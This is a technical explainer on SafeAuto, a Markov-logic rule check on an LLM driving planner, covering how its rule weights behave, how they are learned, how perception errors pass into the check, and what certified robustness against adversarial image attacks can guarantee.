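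The weights of rules that support the same conclusion add up. If there is also a sign telling drivers to slow down, SlowSign(x) ⟹ ¬Accelerate(x) counts against accelerating as well, and two rules that are each too weak to outweigh the planner's proposal may outweigh it together. Because MLLMAccelerate(x) is either true or false, the proposal has the same weight whether the planner rated it slightly or far above the alternatives.

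The result also depends on how the software counts a formula that contains several bans. According to *Recursive Random Fields*, which proposes an extension of Markov logic, the inside of each formula in standard Markov logic is purely logical, so the formula is true or false as a whole. A car that accelerates while passing on the left breaks two of the bans in the red-light formula, but it loses the same 3 points as a car that only accelerates.

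Richardson and Domingos' procedure for building a network instead splits a formula like the red-light one into separate bans and divides its weight equally among them. In the worked example, each of the three bans would then have a weight of 1. Accelerating breaks one ban and satisfies the other two, so it scores 4.5, ahead of Keep at 3.5, and the check would approve it. The check would reject the proposal only if the red-light formula had a weight above 6. Zhang and colleagues' equation counts the formula as a whole, so the problem would arise only if someone moved their weights into software that splits formulas.

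The check can use either the most probable action or the total probability of several actions. Suppose the published red-light formula has a weight of only 1.5. Accelerate then has a probability of 0.43, Keep 0.26, and Decelerate and Stop 0.16 each. The check approves Accelerate because it is the most probable single action, although the probability of doing something else is 0.57. Richardson and Domingos describe queries that compute such totals by adding up the probabilities of all the worlds where a statement holds. For a safety check, the total probability that the car should not accelerate is arguably more useful than the most probable action, and here it would have led the check to reject Accelerate.

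### Hard and soft rules

A rule with a finite weight is soft, because conflicting rules with enough total weight can override it. A hard rule has an infinite weight, so any world that breaks it has a probability of zero. Richardson and Domingos prove that ordinary logic is the limit as all the weights, kept equal, grow to infinity. In that limit, the worlds that satisfy every formula share all the probability equally, provided at least one exists.

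They illustrate the transition with a network that has a single formula. Applied to "red light implies stop", with stopping and not stopping as the only options, the probability of stopping at a red light is 1 / (1 + e^−w), where w is the rule's weight:

| Weight | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.993 |

The probability approaches 1 as the weight grows but never reaches it while the weight is finite. It also depends on the number of available actions. If the car can choose among all 16 single actions in BDD-X, a weight of 3 gives stopping a probability of only 0.57, because the other 15 actions share the remainder. A weight therefore cannot measure how reliably the check enforces a rule unless the list of actions is also known.

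Zhang and colleagues give all their formulas finite weights, and it would not make sense for some of them to be hard. If the planner formulas were hard, no soft traffic rule could override the planner's proposal. If the formula about steady motion were hard, a car that had been holding its speed could keep going or accelerate, but not stop.

The traffic rules are better candidates for hard formulas. If the red-light formula in the worked example were hard, accelerating would have a probability of zero whatever the planner proposed. Keep would still be the most probable action, at 0.45, because a hard rule excludes only the actions that violate it. A hard version of "red implies stop" would give Stop a probability of 1.

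Hard rules leave no room for lawful exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through, and they apply with full force even when the detector reports a light that isn't there. Hard rules can also conflict. DriveLM's formulas forbid stopping beside a white zigzag line. If that rule and "red implies stop" were both hard, the car would have no possible action at a red light beside a zigzag line. Every exp(score) would be zero, so Z would be zero and the probabilities would be undefined. With soft rules, the network would still assign probabilities, and the rule with the greater weight would normally prevail.

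A network can mix finite and infinite weights, as Richardson and Domingos allow. A developer might reserve infinite weights for the few bans that have hardly any exceptions. A ban on accelerating towards a red light in the car's own lane would be a reasonable choice, if perception could reliably match lights to lanes.

### Incompatible actions on the list

The scores make sense only if the list contains actions that a car can carry out. Zhang and colleagues explain that their list is short because a vehicle cannot accelerate and decelerate at once, or turn left and right at once. The DriveLM list excludes such combinations by pairing one of four speeds with one of three directions, which leaves 12 of the 128 worlds that seven action predicates would otherwise allow.

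The BDD-X list contradicts the explanation because it includes (Accelerate, Decelerate) and (TurnLeft, TurnRight), the two combinations that the explanation excludes. It also includes (Accelerate, Stop), (LeftPass, RightPass) and (ChangeToLeftLane, ChangeToRightLane), as well as the 16 single actions and many sensible combinations, such as (Decelerate, Stop) and (Accelerate, TurnRight).

Zhang and colleagues do not comment on these entries. The entries may arise because a BDD-X description covers a stretch of video, during which a car can accelerate and later stop. The formulas cannot express that order, so they treat (Accelerate, Stop) as a car that does both.

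This does real damage under "red implies stop". With the weights from the worked example, (Accelerate, Stop) satisfies all three formulas. The stop satisfies the traffic rule, and the acceleration satisfies both the planner formula and the one about recent motion. Its score is 5.5, well ahead of Stop at 3 and Accelerate at 2.5. Adding it to the four single actions gives these probabilities:

| World | Score | Probability |
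|---|---|---|
| Accelerate and Stop | 5.5 | 0.88 |
| Stop | 3 | 0.07 |
| Accelerate | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Keep | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Decelerate | 0 | 0.004 |

Summing the probabilities of the worlds that contain each action gives a 0.95 probability that the car should stop and a 0.92 probability that it should accelerate. A larger weight on the rule cannot fix this, because the rule adds the same amount to Stop as to (Accelerate, Stop), so the impossible combination always stays 2.5 points ahead. The weights are supposed to resolve conflicts between formulas, but a world with incompatible actions satisfies the formulas on both sides, which leaves no conflict to resolve.

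The published red-light formula avoids this problem because it bans accelerating, so any world that includes Accelerate breaks it. The problem can arise with formulas that require an action. In BDD-X these include the formulas for stop signs, yield signs, merging-traffic signs and yellow left arrows, all of which a decelerating car can satisfy. Suppose the planner proposes to accelerate towards a stop sign on a straight road with no other lights or signs. (Accelerate, Decelerate) then satisfies every formula, and no single action does. If the software used the list as published, a contradictory world would have the highest probability for any positive weights.

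The simplest fix is to delete the impossible combinations from the list. A developer could also keep them and add hard formulas such as ¬(Accelerate(x) ∧ Decelerate(x)), which would give those combinations zero probability. Richardson and Domingos handle a similar case, in which exactly one of a set of predicates must be true, by having their sampling program set one to true and the rest to false in a single step.

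### Ties

Removing the impossible combinations would still leave many ties. In the worked example, Keep had the highest score of the four single actions, 3.5. On the full BDD-X list, at least ten worlds have that score, including (Keep, TurnRight), (Keep, Park) and (Keep, PullOver). They all satisfy the red-light and recent-motion formulas but violate the planner formula. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a way to break ties, so their published formulas do not determine which of these worlds the check would select.

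The ties arise because the planner formulas work in only one direction. MLLMPark(x) ⟹ Park(x) lowers the score of a world in which the planner proposed parking and the car doesn't park, but not of a world in which the car parks without the planner having proposed it. An extra action therefore lowers a world's score only if a traffic rule forbids it. For example, if the planner proposes accelerating on an open road, (Accelerate) and (Accelerate, TurnLeft) have equal scores. Such ties are less likely with DriveLM's list because each of its worlds has exactly one speed and one direction.

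Richardson and Domingos recommend including each predicate as a formula by itself, which they found useful in practice. The formula's weight roughly reflects how common the predicate is. For example, a formula consisting only of Park(x), with a negative weight, would lower the score of every world that includes parking, so parking would need support from another formula to be the most probable action. Neither of SafeAuto's published formula sets contains formulas of this type.

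Another option is to make the planner formulas work in both directions, so that Park(x) is true exactly when MLLMPark(x) is. This would break the ties on an open road, but it would also make the planner's proposals harder to reject. If the planner proposed Accelerate, replacing it with Keep would violate two formulas, the one for Accelerate and the one for Keep. If each had a weight of 2, a red-light rule with a weight of 3 would no longer be enough to reject Accelerate.

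## How the weights are learned

The weights in the examples so far were invented, but SafeAuto's are learned from scenes in which the driver's action was recorded. For each scene, the training program calculates the probability that the network assigns to that action given the observed facts, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

This approach is called discriminative learning. The alternative, generative learning, also fits the weights to the facts themselves, such as how often red lights occur, but the check doesn't need this information. *Complex Events Recognition under Uncertainty in a Sensor Network* (2014), which uses Markov logic to recognise activities, cites earlier work in which discriminative learning gave more accurate weights than the approximation normally used in generative learning.

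### The direction of each change

The gradient shows how much the logarithm of the recorded action's probability would rise for a small increase in a weight. For one scene, it is:

gradient for a weight = observed count − expected count

Each of SafeAuto's formulas has only one grounding, so the observed count is 1 if the recorded action satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected count is the total probability the network currently assigns to the actions that satisfy the formula. Training raises a formula's weight if drivers satisfy the formula more often than the network predicts.

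No equation gives the best weights directly, so the program takes many small steps towards them. *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018), which applies the same method to a related kind of logic, notes that the function has no lower peaks where training could get stuck. Calculating the expected count is often the hard part. According to *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026), the original neural Markov logic networks, which use learned functions instead of written formulas, estimated it by random sampling. SafeAuto can calculate it exactly because its list of actions is short.

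### One step at a red light

In the worked example with the published red-light formula, the car was holding its speed and the planner proposed to accelerate. The network gave Accelerate a probability of 0.14, Keep 0.39, and Decelerate and Stop 0.24 each. Suppose the human driver stopped.

| Formula | Observed count | Expected count | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule | 1 | 0.86 | +0.14 |
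| Planner's proposal | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Recent motion | 0 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

The weight of the recent-motion formula changes most because the network assigned a probability of 0.53 to the car keeping or raising its speed, and the car did neither. Adding the whole gradient would change the weights from 3, 2 and 0.5 to 3.14, 1.86 and −0.03. The probabilities of Stop and Decelerate would both rise from 0.24 to 0.31. They are always equal in this scene because none of the three formulas distinguishes the two actions, so training cannot raise the probability of Stop above 0.5.

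Other recorded actions would have changed the weights differently:

| Driver's action | Red-light rule | Planner's proposal | Recent motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or Decelerate | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.53 |
| Keep | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.47 |
| Accelerate | −0.86 | +0.86 | +0.47 |

The published formula allows a driver either to stop at a red light or to drive through it at a steady speed, so both actions strengthen the rule equally. At these weights, one driver who accelerates offsets six who stop.

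A single scene can't show whether the rule's weight was too low or the planner's was too high, so the step changes both. Scenes with a green light help distinguish these two errors. The planner's weight goes back up when it correctly proposes to accelerate on green, while the red-light rule's weight stays the same because every action satisfies that rule. A traffic rule's weight can therefore rise only in scenes where its condition holds.

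### SafeAuto's settings

Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on a mixture of simulated data and real data from datasets such as BDD-X. They created the simulated data by setting predicates to true or false to represent rare or dangerous situations that the real data lacks.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate (multiplies the gradient at each step) | 0.00001 |
| Regularisation (penalty on large weights) | 0.00001 |
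| Maximum number of passes through the data (epochs) | 300 |
| Early stopping | No gain in accuracy above 0.000001 over 10 epochs |

At this learning rate, the step in the example would raise the red-light rule's weight by only 0.0000014. Accuracy changes only when the most probable action changes in some scene, so the weights could improve slowly for ten epochs without changing accuracy, and training would stop early. The final weights may therefore depend heavily on the starting weights, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

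### How the simulated cases get their labels

A simulated scene has no human driver to supply the correct action, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. They write that they simulated truth values "to perform inference", which could mean that the network labelled the cases itself. If so, the simulated data would mostly reinforce the weights the network already had. If the labels came from a person or a separate program that applied the law, the network could learn rules from them that seldom applied to the recorded drivers. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many of the cases were simulated.

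The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code include the command for training the network, but they don't describe the simulated cases either. They list the network's training as the first step and the planner's fine-tuning three steps later. The planner formulas should reflect how often the planner is right, but the finished planner doesn't exist when the network is trained. The proposals used in training must have come from another source, perhaps an earlier version of the planner. If the recorded actions were used as the proposals, the planner would have seemed to make no mistakes, and its formulas would have received too much weight.

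*R²-Guard* (2024), a related system with a documented training procedure, uses a Markov logic network to decide whether text sent to or from a language model is unsafe. To create training cases, it generates random scores for categories such as self-harm and labels a case unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. The paper reports that weights learned from these cases performed about as well as weights learned from real examples. This is encouraging for simulated data in general, but applying a threshold to scores is much simpler than deciding what a car should do at a junction.

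### Which rules received the highest weights

Zhang and colleagues report that the red-light formula has the highest weight in BDD-X, while in DriveLM the highest weight belongs to RedYieldSign(x) ⟹ ¬Fast(x), which forbids driving fast at a yield sign. They don't publish the DriveLM weights, so readers can't tell how much higher the yield-sign rule's weight is than the red-light rule's.

For BDD-X, a diagram by Zhang and colleagues includes five weights, though they don't specify whether these are the final trained values:

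| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| MLLMStop(x) ⟹ Stop(x) | 10.55 |
| MLLMKeep(x) ⟹ Keep(x) | 10.51 |
| Red-light rule | 10.02 |
| No-left-turn rule | 8.47 |
| Stop-sign rule | 8.03 |

Both planner formulas have higher weights than the red-light rule, so the red-light rule can rank first only among the traffic rules. With planner weights this high, the check could approve illegal proposals. For example, the planner might propose a left turn where a sign prohibits it. The diagram doesn't include the weight for MLLMTurnLeft, but if it is also about 10.5, it outweighs the sign formula's 8.47, and the check approves the turn unless another formula counts against it.

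The stop-sign rule has a similar problem. If a car is holding its speed and the planner proposes Keep, the rule's weight of 8.03 is too small to override the planner's 10.51. The check would still favour slowing or stopping, but only because the published list includes contradictory entries such as (Keep, Stop), which satisfies both formulas. Without those entries, the check would probably approve driving past the stop sign at a steady speed.

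The recorded drives alone are unlikely to have raised a weight from zero to 10. With ordinary gradient steps, one scene changes a weight by at most 0.00001. BDD-X has 16,390 training conversations, so 300 epochs could change a weight by about 49 in total, but only if the rule applied in every scene and the network was completely wrong each time. Red lights appear in only some scenes, and the gradient shrinks as the network learns. The high weights probably come more from the starting values, the simulated cases or a training program that takes larger steps.

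A formula's weight is also a poor measure of its importance, because formulas that apply in the same scenes share the credit for a correct prediction. *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data* (2017) describes learned models of this kind as "often surprisingly hard to interpret", although it is arguing for a competing method.

### Legal force and observed frequency

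The main difficulty is that training on recorded drives measures how often drivers satisfy a formula, which is different from how binding the rule is. In the simplest case, with one rule, two actions and no regularisation, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that drivers satisfy the rule:

| Share of drivers who satisfy the rule | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
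| 99.9% | 6.9 |

If half of all drivers rolled through stop signs without slowing, the stop-sign rule would have no effect on the check, even though the law would be just as binding. Training also doesn't account for harm, so accelerating through a red light and driving fast past a yield sign each count as one broken formula in one scene.

Drivers can break a formula without breaking the law, for example by pulling away after a full stop while the stop sign is still in view, or by accelerating on green while the next lane has a red light. These false violations, and others caused by detection errors, lower the rule's weight just as real offences do. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the recorded drivers broke each formula, though this would be easy to calculate and would help readers judge whether the weights reflect the law or the data.

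A similar effect might explain why the yield sign came first in DriveLM. Drivers are rarely going fast when a yield sign is close enough to detect, but they may still be going fast when a red light is far ahead. This is a guess, and the training set is so small that the order could also be due to chance.

Rare rules have a further disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues added regularisation partly to stop the network from relying too much on common situations, such as driving straight ahead. A penalty on large weights does little to achieve this, and it affects rare rules most. In its usual form, the penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force equal to the weight times the regularisation setting. The opposing force from the data depends on how often the rule applies. The table shows where the two balance for a rule that drivers never break, again with only two actions and with SafeAuto's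 setting of 0.00001:

| Share of scenes where the rule applies | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 |
| 1% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 |

The weights differ by a factor of more than four, even though drivers obey all four rules perfectly. These figures are for training that continues until the weights settle, and early stopping may end it before then.

The weights of the rarest rules could be badly wrong without visibly affecting accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the BDD-X network with only the ten most common of its 20 environmental predicates, accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points, or about two test cases.

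### Remedies and their costs

It makes sense to learn the planner's weights from data, because records of its proposals can show how often it is right. The developer or regulator has to decide how strongly a traffic rule should bind the car, so the rules' weights are better chosen in some other way.

A developer could simulate thousands of scenes in which the planner proposes an illegal action and label each scene with a lawful action. This would give rare rules as much data as common ones. However, a rule often leaves several lawful actions, and the developer has to pick one as the label. If every simulated red light is labeled Stop, training also makes the network rely less on recent motion, as in the worked example. The number of simulated violations also strongly affects the weights.

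Setting the weights by hand makes the choice explicit. The developer can work out the minimum weight for each rule from the formulas that might oppose it. With the weights in the diagram, and without combinations like (Keep, Stop), the stop-sign rule would need a weight greater than 10.51 plus that of the recent-motion formula to prevent a car from holding its speed. The developer can instead specify how often each formula should hold and train the network to match those frequencies. With either method, the developer has to revisit the weights whenever the planner changes. The network's probabilities also no longer describe how people drive, so any threshold that depends on them needs adjusting.

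Hard rules don't require choosing a weight. *End-to-End Relation Extraction using Markov Logic Networks* (2017), which extracts facts from text, combines hard general rules with soft formulas for the predictions of separate classifiers. One of its methods sets each soft weight to the log-odds of the classifier's prediction, so a confidence of 90% becomes a weight of 2.2. A driving check could weight the planner's proposals in the same way, giving less weight to those with lower confidence, provided the planner's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy.

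A hard rule also complicates training. If a recorded driver broke the rule, that action has zero probability however the other weights are adjusted. The developer has to remove the scene or correct the facts before training can work. With a red-light rule as broad as SafeAuto's, that would mean removing every scene in which a driver lawfully accelerated on green beside a lane with a red light.

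## How perception supplies the facts, and what happens when it errs

The weights determine what the check concludes from the facts, but the network cannot correct those facts if they are wrong. SafeAuto treats every fact about lights, signs and recent movements as observed, setting it to true or false before the calculation starts. Raising the weight of the red-light rule therefore makes no difference if the detector misses a red light.

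### Where each fact comes from

| Kind of fact | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Lights and signs | Object detector, on the last of eight video frames | Same detector, on three camera images |
| Lane lines | None | nuScenes map |
| Recent motion | GPT-4o, from past speed, curvature, acceleration and course | GPT-4o, from past speed and course |
| Planner's proposal | GPT-4o, from the planner's sentence | Lookup table |

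The detector is YOLOv8, a neural network that draws boxes around items in an image and labels them. Zhang and colleagues trained it further on LISA, a collection of 43,007 video frames from San Diego with 113,888 traffic lights and 7,855 signs labelled. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, because the footage lasts only 23 minutes and 25 seconds, or about 31 frames per second. It comes from two districts of the city, and the night sequences are meant mainly for testing. Zhang and colleagues then applied the detector to DriveLM's scenes from Boston and Singapore. They give no accuracy figure for it, either on LISA or on their own test scenes.

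For BDD-X, the detector runs on only one frame of the clip. If a truck hides a red light in that frame, the check runs without that fact, even if the other seven frames show the light clearly. A flashing red light may be dark in that frame, and a car waiting at the line may already have passed the point where its camera can capture the stop sign. Combining detections from several frames would prevent many of these misses.

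For DriveLM, the detector receives images from the front, front-left and front-right cameras. The wider view should show more signs, but it may also show more traffic lights that face other roads. This is a particular problem at junctions, because the cross street usually has a red light when the car's own light is green.

The nuScenes map supplies the type of line on each side of the car's lane. Rain and darkness don't affect the map, but it becomes wrong when someone repaints the road. The car also has to know its position precisely enough to identify its lane on the map.

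For recent motion, GPT-4o reads lists of numbers and chooses one predicate for speed and one for direction. The BDD-X prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the speed falls from 7.18 to 0.36 and the answer is HCSStop, although the car is still moving, while in another it falls from 12.31 to 3.00 and the answer is HCSDecelerate. Confusing these two predicates does no harm on BDD-X, since the formulas for both favour slowing or stopping. Confusing left and right matters more. The largest course values in both examples are negative, yet one answer is left and the other is right. Only the curvature differs in sign, so GPT-4o has to infer from the examples that curvature gives the direction.

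One example in the DriveLM prompt gives the answer HCSSlowly, but the formula for a slow car uses the name HCSSlow. Unless the software accepts both names, that formula may never apply. A few lines of code with fixed thresholds could produce all these motion facts more predictably than a language model.

As with the right turn on red, the planner's wording can decide whether a BDD-X rule counts against the proposal. If the planner proposes running a red light and writes that the car "continues" through the intersection, GPT-4o would probably choose Keep, because the prompt translates a car travelling down the road as Keep. Keep satisfies the red-light formula. If the planner instead writes that the car "moves off" through the intersection, GPT-4o may choose Accelerate, which breaks the formula.

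### Missed lights and false lights

SafeAuto cannot distinguish "there is no red light" from "the detector found no red light". If the detector misses a red light, the red-light formula is true whatever the car does, so the scores are the same as at a junction with no light, and the software gives no warning.

The opposite error is a red light that isn't there. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, the light turns green, and the planner correctly proposes to accelerate, but the detector still reports red. With the invented weights used earlier (3 for the red-light rule, 2 for the planner's proposal and 0.5 for recent motion), the four actions score as follows:

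| Action | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 0.08 |
| Keep | 3 | 0.21 |
| Decelerate | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Stop | 3.5 | 0.35 |

The check rejects the proposal, and the car stays where it is. The delay is short if the detector classifies the next image correctly, but if it keeps misclassifying a red shop sign as a signal, the car could stay there for the whole green phase. Detecting the green light as well would not help, because no formula uses it.

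Under the published formula, a false red light is fairly harmless if the car is already moving, because the car can hold its speed. Under "red light implies stop", the same error could make the car brake on an open road with traffic behind it. The stricter rule therefore offers more protection only if the detector seldom reports false red lights.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software keeps the boxes above some threshold. A developer can lower the threshold to miss fewer lights, but this produces more false ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report their threshold or explain how they chose it. The choice also depends on the planner. A missed red light does no harm if the planner was going to stop anyway, while a false one does harm mainly when the planner rightly proposes to go. False lights are therefore more likely to cause trouble with a good planner, although a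 single missed light can have much worse consequences.

### When the detector and the planner fail together

A check is most useful if it succeeds in the scenes where the planner fails, and the detector's overall accuracy does not show whether the check does so. In an invented example with 1,000 red-light scenes, the planner proposes to accelerate in 100 of the 1,000, and the detector misses the light in 100 of the 1,000. The example assumes that whenever the detector finds the light, the check rejects any illegal proposal and the planner's next answer is lawful.

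| How the failures overlap | Illegal proposals | Light also missed | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Partly shared | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Fully shared | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The detector finds 90% of the red lights in every row. The share of violations that remains is the probability that the detector misses the light given that the planner has failed:

remaining violation rate = P(planner fails) × P(detector misses the light | planner fails)

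Some shared errors seem inevitable, because the planner and the detector use the same cameras. Low sun, heavy rain, a dirty lens or a truck in front of the traffic light affects both. Shared errors should be less common when the planner has seen the light but chosen badly, since the detector can probably see it too. A rule check is best suited to correcting this type of error.

SafeAuto's retrieval component also uses the environmental predicates to choose example drives for the planner. If the detector misses a red light, the component is more likely to retrieve drives without one, and the planner may copy what those drivers did. The same error therefore makes the planner more likely to propose an illegal action and prevents the check from rejecting it.

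The planner relies heavily on these predicates, so it and the check are far from independent. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved two examples per scene without using environmental predicates, the planner's answers matched the recorded action in 59.91% of BDD-X cases, compared with 91.00% when they used the predicates. Much of this gain may come from the predicates for recent motion, which are part of the same set, so the figures don't show how much a missed light would mislead the planner.

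To measure the overlap, someone would label the lights by hand in a sample of test scenes, pick out the scenes where the planner's first proposal was illegal, and count how often the detector had missed the light. The labels have to come from a person because a violation that the detector missed doesn't appear in the detector's facts. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, though they name better predicate extraction as future work.

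Using facts from a source that fails for different reasons would reduce the overlap. DriveLM's lane lines already come from a map, which glare and rain do not affect. If the map also recorded the positions of traffic lights, the software could treat "no light detected" at a signalled junction as a warning, and the car could slow down until the detector found the light.

### Removing predicates from the network

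Zhang and colleagues tested how much the network depends on each group of facts. They kept only the most common environmental predicates, retrained the network and again measured accuracy, the share of test cases in which the final action matches the recorded one. They also tested the network without the planner's proposal.

| Facts given to the network | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposal and all environmental predicates | 92.18% | 74.60% |
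| Planner's proposal and the 15 most common | 92.18% | 74.31% |
| Planner's proposal and the 10 most common | 92.10% | 74.30% |
| Planner's proposal and the 5 most common | 87.75% | 74.16% |
| All environmental predicates, without the planner's proposal | 49.88% | 38.83% |

Without the planner's proposal, the network chooses driving actions poorly, as expected given that its facts omit other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and the route, which explain much of what a driver does. The check can therefore only correct a planner that is usually right, and cannot replace one that has failed completely.

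Zhang and colleagues interpret the high accuracy with five predicates as a sign that most of the errors involve those five, and give the red light as an example. The result looks less favourable when compared with the unchecked planner, which was already right in 91.00% of cases on BDD-X with retrieval and the improved training loss. With five environmental predicates, accuracy was 3.25 percentage points lower, so the reduced check seems to have changed more correct answers than wrong ones. The drop could also have come from retrieval, if Zhang and colleagues removed the predicates there too, but they mention retraining only the network.

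The paper doesn't list the five predicates. Every BDD-X scene receives one fact about recent speed and one about recent direction, so several of the five are probably about motion rather than lights or signs. On DriveLM, cutting the list to five lowers the score by 0.44 percentage points, or three of the 685 test cases, which is too few to support a conclusion.

The same table in the paper also gives speed and steering scores for BDD-X. They match the DriveLM scores in every row, although BDD-X has no separate questions about speed and steering. This looks like a copying error. It also affects the BDD-X averages, so only the accuracy figures are usable for BDD-X.

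Removing a predicate and retraining the network does not have the same effect as giving the network a wrong value for that predicate. A network trained without the red-light predicate learns to rely on other facts, but one trained with it has not learned to do so when the detector misses a light. A more direct test of detector errors would keep the trained network, either switch a known share of the facts from true to false or replace the detector's facts with a person's labels, and measure the change in the violation rate.

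### What a true-or-false fact leaves out

A detector gives each traffic light it finds a bounding box and a confidence score. The box's position and size roughly indicate how far away the light is and which lane it controls. SafeAuto reduces all this to a predicate that is either true or false. With a threshold of 0.5, a possible red light with a confidence of 0.45 has no effect on the check, while one with a confidence of 0.55 counts as much as a certain one.

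Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, keep the confidence. Jiawei Zhang, the paper's first author, later led the work on SafeAuto. CARE combines several neural networks, called sensors, with logical rules about how their outputs should fit together. If a sensor reports a fact with confidence z, the fact enters the Markov logic network as a formula by itself, with this weight:

weight = log(z / (1 − z))

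The weight is zero at a confidence of 0.5 and negative below it. If no other formula mentions the fact, its probability in the network is exactly z. The fact is no longer fixed, so other formulas can make it more or less probable. For example, CARE's road-sign rules connect an octagonal shape to a stop sign, so a clearly detected octagon can compensate for low confidence in the stop sign itself.

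In SafeAuto, a rule like that would have no effect, because the shape and the sign would both be observed facts and the formula would cancel out. To benefit from the rule, SafeAuto would have to treat the sign as unknown and the detector's output as evidence about it.

A complication arises when one of the unknowns is an action. In the introductory example, "red light implies stop" has a weight of 3, the planner's proposal to accelerate has a weight of 1, and the car can only accelerate or stop. If the light is also unknown, there are four worlds, because the light can be red or not red and the car can accelerate or stop in either case. The next table shows the probability of stopping under three methods. The last method calculates it once with a red light and once without, then averages the two results, weighted by the detector's confidence.

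| Confidence that the light is red | Threshold of 0.5 | Confidence as a weight | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Both alternatives remove the sudden jump at 0.5. But when the confidence is used as a weight, the check favours stopping only if the detector's confidence in the red light is at least 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the average. The threshold is higher because the planner's proposal now also affects the probability that the light is red. If the car accelerates, a world with no red light satisfies both the traffic rule and the planner formula, so that world gains probability. With a confidence of 0.90, the planner's proposal to accelerate is enough to lower the probability of a red light to 0.73.

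A planner's decision to go is poor evidence that the light is green, so a safety check should not let that decision raise the estimated probability of a green light. Averaging over the combinations of uncertain facts avoids this problem because it leaves the detector's confidence unchanged. The software has to repeat the calculation for each combination, but a scene rarely has more than a few uncertain facts.

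Both methods require accurate confidence scores. Of the lights that the detector labels red with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be red. A developer can test this on labelled images and adjust the scores. Lights that the detector misses are harder to handle because they may have no box and therefore no score. Setting their confidence to zero would give a weight of minus infinity, which rules out a red light completely. A small positive value, based on how often the detector misses lights, would be safer.

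### Guarantees against deliberate attacks

Someone may also cause an error on purpose, by making small, carefully chosen changes to an image so that a neural network misreads it. A few stickers on a sign may be enough. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer for a particular input. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that combine Markov logic networks with such certificates, but they report no certificate for SafeAuto.

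The earlier of the two papers, *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022), separates the system into sensors, which are neural networks that recognise individual facts, and a Markov logic network that reasons about those facts. It shows that certifying the Markov logic network is computationally hard in general, then derives a bound on how much the network's result can change when an attack alters the sensors' outputs. The paper's code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, covers five tasks: road signs, stock-market news, photographs of primates, images of short words, and handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues report that adding the rules gave significantly stronger certificates than the best methods without them.

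The computational difficulty would hardly matter for SafeAuto, because the BDD-X set has only 12 predicates for lights and signs. A program could run the check on all 4,096 combinations of them for a given proposal and recent motion. The results would often be discouraging, though, because an attacker can change the answer by hiding a red light if it is the only fact that counts against accelerating.

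CARE's certificates cover the sensors and the rules together. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the winning answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ at 0.25, a winner at 99% and a runner-up at 1%, the radius is 0.58. For images, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On the animal photographs, Zhang, Li and colleagues certified the results with 99.9% confidence using 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which is more than a moving car could process for every frame.

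Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. In the table, the multi-task model is a single network that was trained on the same additional labels as CARE's sensors but has no rules.

| Task | Radius | Best earlier method | Multi-task model | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animal species | 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
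| 50 short words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 German road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

CARE's gains on animals and words are large. On PDF files, the multi-task model achieves nearly all of the same improvement, so the extra labels probably matter more than the rules. On road signs, the task closest to driving, CARE is only 1.1 percentage points ahead of the best earlier method. CARE also replaces exact reasoning with a neural network that learns to approximate the Markov logic network. This neural network trains on the correct labels as well as the rules, which may explain part of the gains on the other tasks.

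Certified accuracy rose with the number of sensors. For the animals, CARE has 113 sensors in addition to the main classifier, for attributes such as "furry" and for broader groups of species. At the strongest noise level and a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy was 29.2% with 10 of these sensors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all 113. (The 61.0% is from a separate comparison, so it differs slightly from the table.) The sensors also tended to fail separately. When Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked one of 12 sensors, only a few of the others gave wrong answers, and the rules could often correct the result.

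SafeAuto has little of this redundancy. A single detector supplies all 12 facts about lights and signs in BDD-X, and no formula checks any of those facts against another. An attack on the detector could change several facts at once. CARE's results are therefore weak evidence that SafeAuto's check would withstand an attack, even though both use Markov logic networks.

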